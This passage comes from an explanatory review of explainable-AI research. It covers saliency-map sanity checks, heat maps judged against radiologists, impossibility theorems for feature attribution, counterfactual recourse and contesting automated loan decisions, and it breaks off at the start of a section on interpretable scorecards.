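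The developers of integrated gradients replied in 2018 that their method passes the randomisation tests if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomisation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used in the sanity checks. If a picture contains only one centred object, a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight that object. They built tasks with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation also passed the checks on these tasks.

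In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found two further problems. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it never resembles the map before it. Randomising a layer may also leave much of the network's behaviour intact. In one network with connections that carry signals around a layer, the outputs before and after randomisation remained clearly correlated, so a faithful map ought to stay similar too. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. They admit that this test is also flawed, because blurring patches creates images unlike any the network has seen.

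The critics still accept that a map must depend on the model it explains. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check but not use it to rank methods that pass. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls passing it necessary but not sufficient. Whether a method passes can also depend on which layers the tester randomises. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), shuffling the layers cumulatively left correlations of 0.30 or less with the original map, but shuffling the fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92.

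### Heat maps against radiologists' markings

Medical researchers have mostly asked the more practical question of whether a heat map highlights the place where a doctor sees the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). The maps located disease less accurately than the radiologists did, and Grad-CAM's gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

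Heat maps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings that radiologists had outlined on the Stanford X-rays, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer design for which Grad-CAM needs adapting. Other radiologists, asked to mark one point for each finding, hit the outline 88.8% of the time. Results varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but 5.3% of thickened lung linings in Hanoi.

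An enlarged heart is easy to locate on a chest X-ray because hearts are always in much the same place. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) tested how much of a heat map's success comes from position alone. Qiu drew a box around the map's bright region and compared it with boxes of the same size placed at the centre, at random or slightly to one side. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box was right every time under a lenient scoring rule. Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the best of these substitutes on only two to four of seven findings in the NIH data and two of eight in the Stanford data. Radiologists beat the best substitute on four to seven findings, so the comparison was not impossibly hard.

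Doctors who review finished heat maps rate them more favorably. Clinicians judged that 95 of 100 maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, at least partly matched the expected abnormality. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the review included no maps from cases where the network was wrong. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, raters reported strong agreement for 74.7% of maps, but they estimated by eye how much each map overlapped with regions they had only imagined.

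A miss doesn't prove that the map is unfaithful, either. As Sundararajan and colleagues point out, a network may use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly, and a faithful map would then highlight the leaf. Conversely, Qiu's own method improved the overlap with the radiologists' boxes, but of the three methods tested, it was the least faithful to what the classifier responded to. It combines a heat map with a second map of unusual-looking areas, produced by a network trained without diagnoses.

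### Whether a map can expose a spurious cue

Developers often want a heat map to reveal the cue a network relies on, as LIME did with the snow in the wolf photographs. A fair test of this needs a network whose cue is already known, and Yona and Greenfeld's two-object tasks come close to providing one. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both halves. This is encouraging, but the evidence consists of example pictures rather than scores. The two objects also sat side by side, and a cue that covers the diseased area in a medical image, or tints the whole image, would be much harder to see in a heat map.

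Even a cue that a heat map clearly highlights needs interpretation. Haufe and colleagues cite a case where explanation methods helped researchers find a watermark that a network was using as a shortcut. But gradients and integrated gradients also give weight to suppressors, such as the payday effect in Ben's bank balance, and lighting could be a suppressor in a photograph. So a developer who sees a highlighted watermark still has to retrain the network without it, as with the snow.

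Doctors at a new hospital usually can't do that, and would like the map to warn them when a prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether it could, using more than 300,000 decisions per network. They measured how far each map was concentrated on the chest rather than the edges of the image, where irrelevant markings might be. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms. Yet for the convolutional network, fewer than 3% of flags had maps less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread map, and the maps for false alarms looked much like those for correct flags.

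The network's confidence ranked a correct flag above a false alarm 61–69% of the time. The heat map's concentration on the chest did so 48–54% of the time, close to chance, except for the convolutional network in Hanoi, where the figure was 62%. Even there, it didn't help in practice, because at NIH, among equally confident flags, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often. A warning system tuned at NIH therefore performed worse in Hanoi when it took the maps into account.

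Both networks had passed the weight-randomisation test, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned. In this kind of convolutional network, the cells of the map add up to the class score, apart from a constant, before negative values are set to zero. The map therefore shows how the score is spread over the image but gives no independent check on it. When a network confidently reports a disease that isn't there, it has found strong evidence for that disease, and this evidence usually lies inside the chest too.

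## What has been proved about the limits of explaining single decisions

The failures described so far belong to particular methods. Since 2022, several theorems have established limits on whole families of methods, which leaves developers less room to avoid such failures by finding a better method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves one about ranking correlated inputs across retrained models, but the theorems below concern one decision by one fixed model. They all depend on assumptions about which models are possible, so much of the argument is over whether those assumptions hold for a real bank.

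### Attributions that add up can still mislead

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions φⱼ add up to the difference between the score of the case x and the score of the reference x′ (or the average score, if there are many references):

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − f(x′)

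The reference point is essential here. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that gives everyone the same non-zero score. No input affects the score, so every attribution should be zero, but then the attributions cannot add up to the score.

Linearity concerns models that are sums. If each part of the sum uses only one input, that input gets the attribution its own part would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. For a sum of this kind, the two conditions together fix the answer:

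φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ)

This formula uses only the values of fⱼ at the case and at the reference. Suppose banks A and B both use a score of 20 + 10b plus an income part, which is 20a at bank A and 40a² − 20a at bank B. Both income parts equal 0 when a = 0 and 20 when a = 1. So if the reference has regular income, SHAP and integrated gradients give our applicant −20 for income at both banks. But slightly more regular income would raise the applicant's score at bank A and lower it at bank B.

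Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions and must decide whether some claim about the model is true, such as "slightly more regular income would raise the score". Sensitivity is the lowest probability of accepting the claim across all the models for which it is true. Specificity is the lowest probability of rejecting it across all the models for which it is false. Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets ½ for each. The theorem is that, for any complete and linear method and any rule for interpreting its output,

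sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The proof uses two models with the same attributions, like banks A and B, where the claim is true for one and false for the other. If the rule accepts the claim with probability p when the attribution is −20, it is right with probability p at bank A and 1 − p at bank B. These probabilities add up to 1, so the guaranteed success rates can't add up to more than 1.

The theorem holds only if the class of possible models is rich enough to contain such pairs, a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily meet. The references also must not all lie so close to the case that the local behaviour can be worked out from completeness alone. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. The gradients for income are 20 at bank A and −20 at bank B, which correctly describe the effect of a small enough change in income.

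A method that is not guaranteed to work on every possible model could still work on most models that people actually train. But the models it fails on can be very simple, as with banks A and B.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model to find out. If our applicant wants to know whether perfectly regular income would be enough on its own, the bank can enter a = 1 and b = 0, get 40, and answer no. Broader questions need sampling. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,500 random queries are enough to estimate what share of a specified set of changes would lead to approval, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence. This holds for any model with any number of inputs. But sampling can miss rare exceptions, and an applicant can get these answers only if the bank gives them access to the model or runs the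 queries for them.

### Consistent advice can conflict with useful advice

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that, in general, no attribution method, complete or not, can be both robust and recourse-sensitive. A method is robust if its attributions change continuously with the input, so that they never jump between two nearly identical applicants. It is recourse-sensitive if its attributions, read as an arrow, point towards a change that would help the applicant.

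More exactly, suppose a person can change their inputs by a distance of at most δ. Let T(x) be the set of inputs that someone at x can reach and that would give them a good enough result. Whenever T(x) isn't empty, a recourse-sensitive method must satisfy

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

This requirement is lenient because the arrow can have any length and point to any option that works. Even so, for any δ above zero there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both robust and recourse-sensitive. The theorem assumes that the person cares only about the model's output before and after the change, that they are sometimes unsatisfied but could become satisfied, and that the possible inputs include a line longer than δ.

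Van Erven once tried to get a Dutch railway card and couldn't work out why the system rejected his photograph. This inspired an example in which a website accepts a photograph only if the person contrasts enough with the background. Let x be the brightness of the background minus that of the person. Suppose the site accepts the photograph if x² ≥ 1, and the user can change x by up to 1.5.

At x = −0.75, the user has to darken the background, because lightening it as far as possible only gets x to 0.75. At x = 0.75, the user has to lighten it. The attribution must therefore be negative at −0.75 and positive at 0.75, and if it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point the user could fix the photograph by either darkening or lightening the background, but an attribution of zero indicates neither.

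Fokkema and colleagues tried LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on such photographs. For one rejected picture, every method produced a flat map that did not show the user how to improve the picture.

The conflict arises around cases where the best advice switches from one option to another. There may be few such cases, but everyone close to one has a near neighbour who gets very different advice. Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first and accept that advice sometimes changes abruptly between similar cases. They also suggest listing several options, which here would mean telling the user to make the background either darker or lighter.

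They show that both properties are possible if the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that if the bank approves two applicants, it also approves anyone on the straight line between them. An arrow to the nearest approved point then always leads to approval, provided the person can reach that point, and it changes only slightly between similar applicants. The set of inputs our bank's model approves is convex. On a chart with the two inputs as axes, the approved point nearest our applicant is about a = 0.67 and b = 0.55, a distance of 0.87. Adding a second route to approval could make the set non-convex, as accepting both light and dark backgrounds does in the photograph rule.

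### Whether an explanation rules anything out

An explanation can also be accurate and yet reveal nothing about how the model treats anyone else. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) define this precisely in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. Let 𝓕 be the class of models that the applicant thinks possible. Learning their score narrows 𝓕 to 𝓕_predict, the models that give the applicant that score. The explanation narrows 𝓕_predict to 𝓕_explain, the models that would also give the same explanation.

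Ruling out one model is too easy a test. A decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no splits, gives everyone in the same final group the same score, so its gradient is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero rules out only trees with a split exactly at the applicant's values. Günther and colleagues therefore take a random sample S of other inputs and consider every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. An explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that it shortens this list:

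P(𝓕_explain on S ⊊ 𝓕_predict on S) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the first set is strictly smaller than and contained in the second.

To see how an explanation can fail this test, compare the bank's model f with

g = f + 100a²b²

The extra term and its slopes are zero at a = 0 and b = 0, so both models give the applicant a score of 20 and a gradient of (20, 10). At a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, f gives 49.5, which means refusal, while g gives 61.75, which means approval. An applicant who has only the score and the gradient can't tell which model the bank uses, or whether reaching those values would get them the loan.

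SHAP with an ideal customer as the reference would distinguish f from g, because g gives that customer 180 instead of 80. But suppose we add 100ab(1 − a)(1 − b) to f instead. This term is zero whenever either input is 0 or 1. The applicant's score and gradient don't change, nor do the −35 and −25 from SHAP and integrated gradients. Yet the new model approves an applicant with a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, with a score of 54.75.

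Günther and colleagues prove that this happens in general when the class of possible models is unrestricted. For gradients, they take any model that matches the applicant's score and alter it only in a region around the applicant too small to contain any of the sampled inputs. This gives the model the required explanation without changing its scores for the sample.

Their results also cover anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "the bank refuses anyone whose a is below 0.4", reported with the share of matching cases for which it holds.

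| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slopes, or any polynomial | A function with limits on its slopes and on how fast they change, or a polynomial of limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP with marginal averaging | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
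| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | (no such result) | A tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Any counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | A tree of limited depth, or a function with a limit on its slopes if the bank also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | (no such result) | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function |

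Limiting a model's slopes isn't enough to make gradients informative, because a slope can still change from one extreme to the other within a tiny distance. SHAP can be uninformative even when the model is a sum of separate trees, one for each input. This is usually considered the ideal case for SHAP, because it recovers each tree's contribution exactly. But it does so only at the applicant's own values, and trees of unlimited depth can give any output at other values.

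Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals do better because they describe a whole region. The rule about a below 0.4 has no exceptions under f, but under g someone with a = 0.3 and no debts is an exception, with a score of 54. The nearest counterfactual also differs between the two models. Under f, the bank refuses everyone within 0.86 of our applicant and a little beyond. Under g, it approves the point a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, which is slightly closer to the applicant than f's nearest approved point. In practice, counterfactual software usually searches for a nearby point without proving that it is the nearest.

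Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). The theorem covers only what someone can rule out with certainty. Analysts often average SHAP values over many customers to understand a model, and it is still unknown whether such collections of explanations could make some models very unlikely. It is also unknown how far the results extend to images and text.

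The positive results are also weaker than they may sound, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny neighbourhood. The definition doesn't measure how much anyone learns from the explanation or whether they could use what they learned.

### Whether real models are simpler than the theorems assume

The photograph rule is just a square, and g is a short polynomial without sudden jumps. Perhaps nobody would build these models on purpose, and the bank's own trained model may be smoother. But some real models are also far from smooth, like the image network whose fluctuating slopes prompted SmoothGrad. Günther and colleagues show a random forest, a common model for tabular data that combines many decision trees, whose decision changes almost as soon as one moves away from a counterfactual.

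Even if the bank's model is smooth, the applicant has to know how smooth it is. An applicant who can't rule out g learns nothing from the gradient about whether a = 0.7 and b = 0.5 is enough, whichever model the bank uses. The developers are better placed because they can treat an explanation as a hint and test it. Günther and colleagues accept this use and object mainly to explanations that people must rely on when the stakes are high.

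### What the bank would have to disclose

For a gradient, the missing information is a limit β on how fast the gradient can change. The score h at another point y can then differ from the straight-line prediction by at most

|h(y) − h(x) − ∇h(x)·(y − x)| ≤ (β/2) × ‖y − x‖²

where ∇h(x) is the gradient at x and ‖y − x‖ is the distance between the points. For f, β is 30. With this number and the gradient, our applicant can work out that the bank would refuse anyone within 0.85 of their position. This is nearly the whole 0.87 to the nearest approved point. For g, β is 630 across the full range of inputs, and the same gradient guarantees refusal only within 0.27.

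The bank could also disclose a local limit. Günther and colleagues show that such a limit is enough to make gradients informative when slopes are bounded. Within 0.5 of our applicant, the gradient of g changes at a rate of at most 105, which guarantees refusal at every point within that distance.

Counterfactuals need a different limit. Suppose the bank tells our applicant that regular income and no debts would score 80, and that the score never changes by more than 65 points per unit of distance. The applicant then knows they don't have to reach that target exactly, because the bank would approve anyone within 0.46 units of it. For a decision tree, the bank would have to disclose the maximum depth.

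These limits have to be guarantees, because a bank that tested only some nearby cases could miss a small region where the model behaves differently. If the model is secret, someone outside the bank would also need to check the limits. For a model with hundreds of inputs, a guaranteed limit may be so loose that it supports almost no conclusion. The limit is easier to check for a shallow decision tree, but the bank could simply show the applicant a tree that shallow.

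## Counterfactual explanations for changing or contesting a decision

A bank that keeps its model secret can still tell a refused applicant what would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies explain automated decisions this way. In their example, a lender tells someone who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have got them the loan. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The EU's highest court has since accepted this kind of explanation.

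### The smallest change that flips the decision

Wachter and colleagues look for an altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x but gets a target score y′. They solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalizes missing the target, and d is the distance between the two cases. In practice, the computer starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, and raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. Our applicant scores 20 and needs 50. If λ is 0.001, changing nothing gives a total of 0.001 × 30² = 0.9. If distance is the sum of the changes in the two inputs, every approved point is at least 1.2 away, so the search stops short of approval. If λ is 1, changing nothing gives a total of 900, and the search goes almost all the way to 50.

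Many different cases reach 50. One has perfectly regular income and somewhat lower debts (a = 1, b = 0.25), and another has no debts and somewhat more regular income (a = 0.4, b = 1). Which one the bank reports depends on the distance measure. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values for input k from the median value. A change therefore counts as small if people differ a lot on that input.

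| Distance measure | Nearest approved point |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | a = 0.67, b = 0.55 |
| Suggested measure, if income regularity varies three times as much as freedom from debt | a = 1, b = 0.25 |
| Suggested measure, if freedom from debt varies three times as much as income regularity | a = 0.4, b = 1 |

So the applicant may hear mainly about income or mainly about debts, even though the model and the applicant's circumstances are the same. The suggested measure also depends on how much other customers differ from each other, which is a poor guide to what this applicant could easily change.

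Wachter and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4, far above any real one, and an exam score of 20.6. Their suggested distance measure left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

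For Black students, the counterfactuals changed race as well as the exam score, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it is only one of many changes that would have altered the result. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which a company can find by starting the search from different random points.

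### A changed input is not an action

The counterfactual with a = 1 and b = 0.25 lists two changes, but the applicant may only need to get a regular job. If the job also let the applicant pay off some debts, raising b to 0.3, the score would be 20 + 20 + 3 + 9 = 52, and the bank would approve.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that lenders should recommend actions instead of changed inputs. They predict the effect of an action in three steps:

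1. Work out what is particular to this person. Suppose b = 0.3a + u, where u stands for everything else that affects debts. Our applicant has a = 0 and b = 0, so u = 0.
2. Set the input that the person acts on to its new value, here a = 1.
3. Recalculate the inputs that depend on it, keeping u the same, and run the model. This gives b = 0.3 and a score of 52.

They then search for the feasible action that takes the least effort and leads to approval. In one of their examples, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000, so a counterfactual might be a raise of that size. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough for approval.

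The advice can also fail because changing one input changes another. A counterfactual might recommend growing rice at a higher altitude, but higher fields are colder, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the listed inputs produces the stated result only if those inputs don't affect any others.

Karimi and colleagues also compared the two kinds of advice on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 and been refused, the counterfactual advice was to wait until he was 38, while the causal advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less. Across 50 refused applicants, the counterfactual advice took on average 39% more effort to follow than the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. But they measured effort with their own formula and assumed which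 inputs affect which, so the experiment doesn't show how real applicants would have fared.

The causal advice depends on knowing how strongly one input affects another. In the loan example, the job has to raise b by at least 0.25, or the bank will refuse again. Probably nobody involved knows that number. The bank's records show that income and debts are correlated, but not which affects the other. The applicant knows what they earn and owe, but not how the bank's model works. Karimi and colleagues admit that the true causal model is rarely known, but add that plain counterfactual advice also makes a causal assumption, that changing one input doesn't change the others.

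Later methods need less knowledge. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes one that allows for hidden common causes by only setting bounds on an action's expected effect. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses outcomes for the same person before and after they act, such as the exam results of a student who fails, goes to the teacher's office hours and retakes the exam. A bank could collect similar data from people who reapply, but these may be the people whose circumstances improved most.

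### Raising the score without lowering the risk

Even if the bank knows how an action affects every input, the action may not make the applicant more likely to repay, as with the seasonal worker who arranges twelve equal payments.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when many people follow such advice. In its example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. The model favours people with a master's degree in software engineering and people who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for the degree teaches programming, but software can fake daily GitHub activity. If many applicants use such software, GitHub activity stops predicting skill, and the company's next model may ignore it, in which case the company would reject people who had done what it recommended.

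König and colleagues compare three kinds of advice:

- A counterfactual gives the nearest inputs that the model would accept.
- Causal recourse gives the cheapest action that makes acceptance likely.
- Improvement-focused recourse gives the cheapest action that makes the person likely to be qualified, or in a bank's case, likely to repay.

Advice provably stays valid after the model is retrained if, among people whose inputs are the same after they act, the action they took gives no further information about whether they qualify. This condition can fail if the advice tells people to change a sign of being qualified rather than a cause of it, such as GitHub activity, or if such signs determine who gets which advice. In experiments, counterfactuals and causal recourse often became invalid after retraining, but improvement-focused recourse stayed valid in a wide range of settings.

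Improvement-focused advice requires the bank to know what makes people repay, and even then the advice may not help the applicant. If long illness caused most past defaults, the bank would have to advise an ill applicant to recover, which the applicant may be unable to do.

### When good advice expires

The nearest counterfactual leaves no margin for error, because it lies exactly on the approval threshold. Suppose the bank retrains its model and the number multiplying ab falls from 30 to 28. The applicant with a = 1 and b = 0.25 now scores 49.5 and the one with a = 0.4 and b = 1 scores 49.2, so the bank refuses both.

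Researchers have developed methods meant to give advice that remains valid after such changes, but the published results are only partly reproducible. *RecourseBench* (2026) reran one of these methods, ROAR, and came within 15% of the published figure on 36 of 72 measurements. The share of recommendations that remained valid generally matched, but the amount of change they required often didn't. For another method, SNS, 17 of 36 measurements matched. One match was a 0% failure rate on German credit data when the model was retrained without one of its training cases. That is encouraging, but a bank that retrains on a new year's customers changes its data far more.

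Advice can also fail when the model stays the same. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that getting a degree or reducing debt can take months or years, while prices and interest rates change. Our applicant might find a regular job and expect b to reach 0.3, but higher interest payments might keep it at 0.2. The score would then be 48 instead of 52. In simulations, even methods designed to be robust failed more often as the trend in the data grew stronger. De Toni and colleagues propose basing advice on the conditions expected when the person will have finished acting on it. How well this works depends on how accurately those conditions can be forecast.

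Competition between applicants can also make the advice fail. If a bank can fund only a fixed number of loans and many refused applicants improve their scores, the threshold may rise to 55, and a score of 52 will no longer be enough. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) proposes choosing who receives recommendations and what score they should aim for. Individual targets can make the advice succeed more often but take more effort to meet. A single target for everyone is generally a good compromise if a low or medium success rate is acceptable.

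Wachter and colleagues suggest that the bank could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of their counterfactual within a set period, or to keep using the old model for that person. This would protect applicants if the bank retrained its model, but the bank would have to lend to the seasonal worker whose risk hasn't changed. A bank would therefore find it easier to make such promises about actions that really reduce the risk of default.

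### Why an error nearby doesn't overturn a refusal

Recourse takes it for granted that the bank was right to refuse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start with an applicant who thinks the bank was wrong. They distinguish three decisions:

- The normatively correct decision fits the fact that the lender cares about. A bank would lend to exactly those people who will repay.
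- The epistemically correct decision is the best one possible with the lender's chosen inputs. It approves people whose true probability of repaying, given the true values of those inputs, is above the lender's threshold.
- The actual decision relies on the model's estimate of that probability and on the values that the lender has on file.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct decision, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. A bank may be epistemically correct to lend to someone with a good salary and few debts, even if that person later loses their job and defaults.

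An explanation that clashes with common sense can suggest that a model has made a mistake without showing which decision is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and found that it refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Such similar requests should surely get the same answer, so at least one of these decisions is wrong. But the approval could be the wrong one, in which case the applicant has no claim to the loan.

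LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight for the same applicant, as if asking for more made someone a safer borrower. This is even weaker evidence, because it may show only that some of the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the true probability of repaying equals an input x, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. For x above 0.5, the model estimates the probability as 2 − 2x. At x = 0.6, the estimate is 0.8 and falls as x rises, although the true probability increases. But the model still approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7, and all of those approvals are correct.

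In 2018, the developers of LIME introduced anchors, which are rules such as "refuse if a is below 0.4". A rule's coverage is the share of all cases that meet its condition, and its precision is the share of those cases in which the model makes the decision the rule states. If applicants are spread evenly over both inputs of the loan model, the example rule has a coverage of 40% and a precision of 100%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 increases the coverage to 50% but lowers the precision to 98%, because the bank approves a few people in the added range who have almost no debts.

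This can help with recourse, since our applicant can see that paying off debts won't be enough while a is below 0.4. For contesting a refusal, Freiesleben and colleagues compare anchors with people's beliefs about what should be a sufficient reason for approval. A conflict between the two again proves only that the model is wrong about someone similar to the applicant. If the belief is correct and applies to the applicant, the refusal is wrong, but the applicant could have worked that out without the anchor.

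### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence should lead a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. One is evidence that the applicant's data are wrong. They want applicants to be able to see the values on file and run the model with corrected ones. If an applicant can prove that a value is wrong and correcting it changes the decision, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model.

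Applicants may need to test several corrections together. Suppose the debts on our applicant's record belong to someone else, and a software fault has recorded the applicant's regular wages as irregular. Correcting only the debts raises the score to 30, and correcting only the income raises it to 40, so the bank would still refuse. Correcting both raises it to 80. An applicant who tried one correction at a time would wrongly conclude that neither error mattered.

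A decision-maker should also reconsider when someone offers important information that the model doesn't use. For example, a student accused of cheating by a system could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with extra information makes no more mistakes on average than an ideal model without it. This only weakly supports reversing a bank's decision, because the bank has no ideal model for judging evidence such as a letter from a new employer, and applicants will tend to submit only the evidence that helps them.

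The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which is disagreement between equally good models about the same case. If 30 of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse, at least 30 are wrong, whichever answer is correct. But this minimum can never exceed half the models, so it cannot show by itself that a refusal is probably wrong.

Court records give some support to the view that people need evidence more than explanations. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examined 168 lawsuits over algorithmic decisions and found that the main obstacle was lack of access to evidence in 126 of them (75%), and not knowing why the decision was made in only 7%. The 7% figure probably understates the problem of opacity, since people who don't know why they were refused may never reach court.

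### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for evidence. It only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it wouldn't be enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the German applicant could demand a review, because it is suspicious that asking for 38 more would turn a refusal into an approval. The two papers therefore disagree less about counterfactuals than they seem to.

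Even so, Huang and Grote find that a single counterfactual often fails to meet the lower standard. They imagine a hiring model that rejects Kenji, who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Only the second fact gives him grounds to contest the decision, but a method that looks for the smallest change may report the first. Testing for discrimination can also take many queries, because changing race or sex alone might make no difference while changing both does. With ten such features and one alternative value for each, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

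Sometimes a person needs expert knowledge to see why a counterfactual matters. In another example, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but wouldn't predict this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the link between vegan diets and fatigue probably doesn't apply to him.

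Counterfactuals are also an unreliable way to find wrong data. If a bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file for an applicant, a counterfactual will reveal the error only if it mentions that ratio. Huang and Grote think the bank should simply ask people to check their records. Wachter and colleagues had recommended counterfactuals partly because a company may hold tens of thousands of items about someone, too many for anyone to check. Checking the record is better for a short loan application, but with a file that large, a counterfactual could suggest where to look first.

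Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and query the model several times. Case workers would help them decide what to ask. For instance, a case worker who knew that Kyle Behm had bipolar disorder could have suggested testing whether his personality test results were the reason he didn't get the job. Letting people choose the counterfactuals would also make it harder for companies to report only the ones that suit them.

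### What this would cost the lender

People can use queries to reconstruct a model. Anyone who knew the general form of our bank's formula could work out the rest from the four scores 20, 40, 30 and 80. A model with hundreds of inputs would take many more queries, and the bank could reveal less by answering only "approve" or "refuse". Huang and Grote accept a limit on the number of queries, since otherwise people might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from its answers. But a limit is hardest on applicants who don't know what to ask, which makes the case workers more important and adds their wages to the cost.

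People could also use the answers to manipulate their inputs. Huang and Grote worry that people who are already well off would be best at this, which could increase inequality. Freiesleben and colleagues' proposals would burden the lender, which would have to train many models, make sure each one is fair, and pay staff to consider extra evidence. They reply that if a lender can't give people enough support to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them.

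Neither paper estimates these costs or tests its proposal on real applicants. Showing people their data and rerunning the model with any corrections they can prove is probably the best place to start, because it is cheap and requiring proof makes manipulation harder. This would help the applicant whose file lists somebody else's debts, but not Kenji, whose data are correct.

Both proposals also depend on the lender's cooperation. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that lenders want to follow their own principles and will reverse a refusal when the evidence calls for it. Huang and Grote expect more resistance, since a company that helps people find its errors may lose their trust or face legal claims. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes involve such resistance, and leave open who should then provide the evidence and mediate.

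## Models simple enough to read directly

A loan applicant would need less cooperation from the bank to contest a refusal if the bank published its model and the model were short enough to read. For data held in tables, such interpretable models are usually scorecards, rule lists or additive models.

### How each one computes an output

A scorecard awards whole-number points and converts the total into an estimated risk. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years.

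| At release | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 more |
| Prior arrests under local ordinances | 1 |
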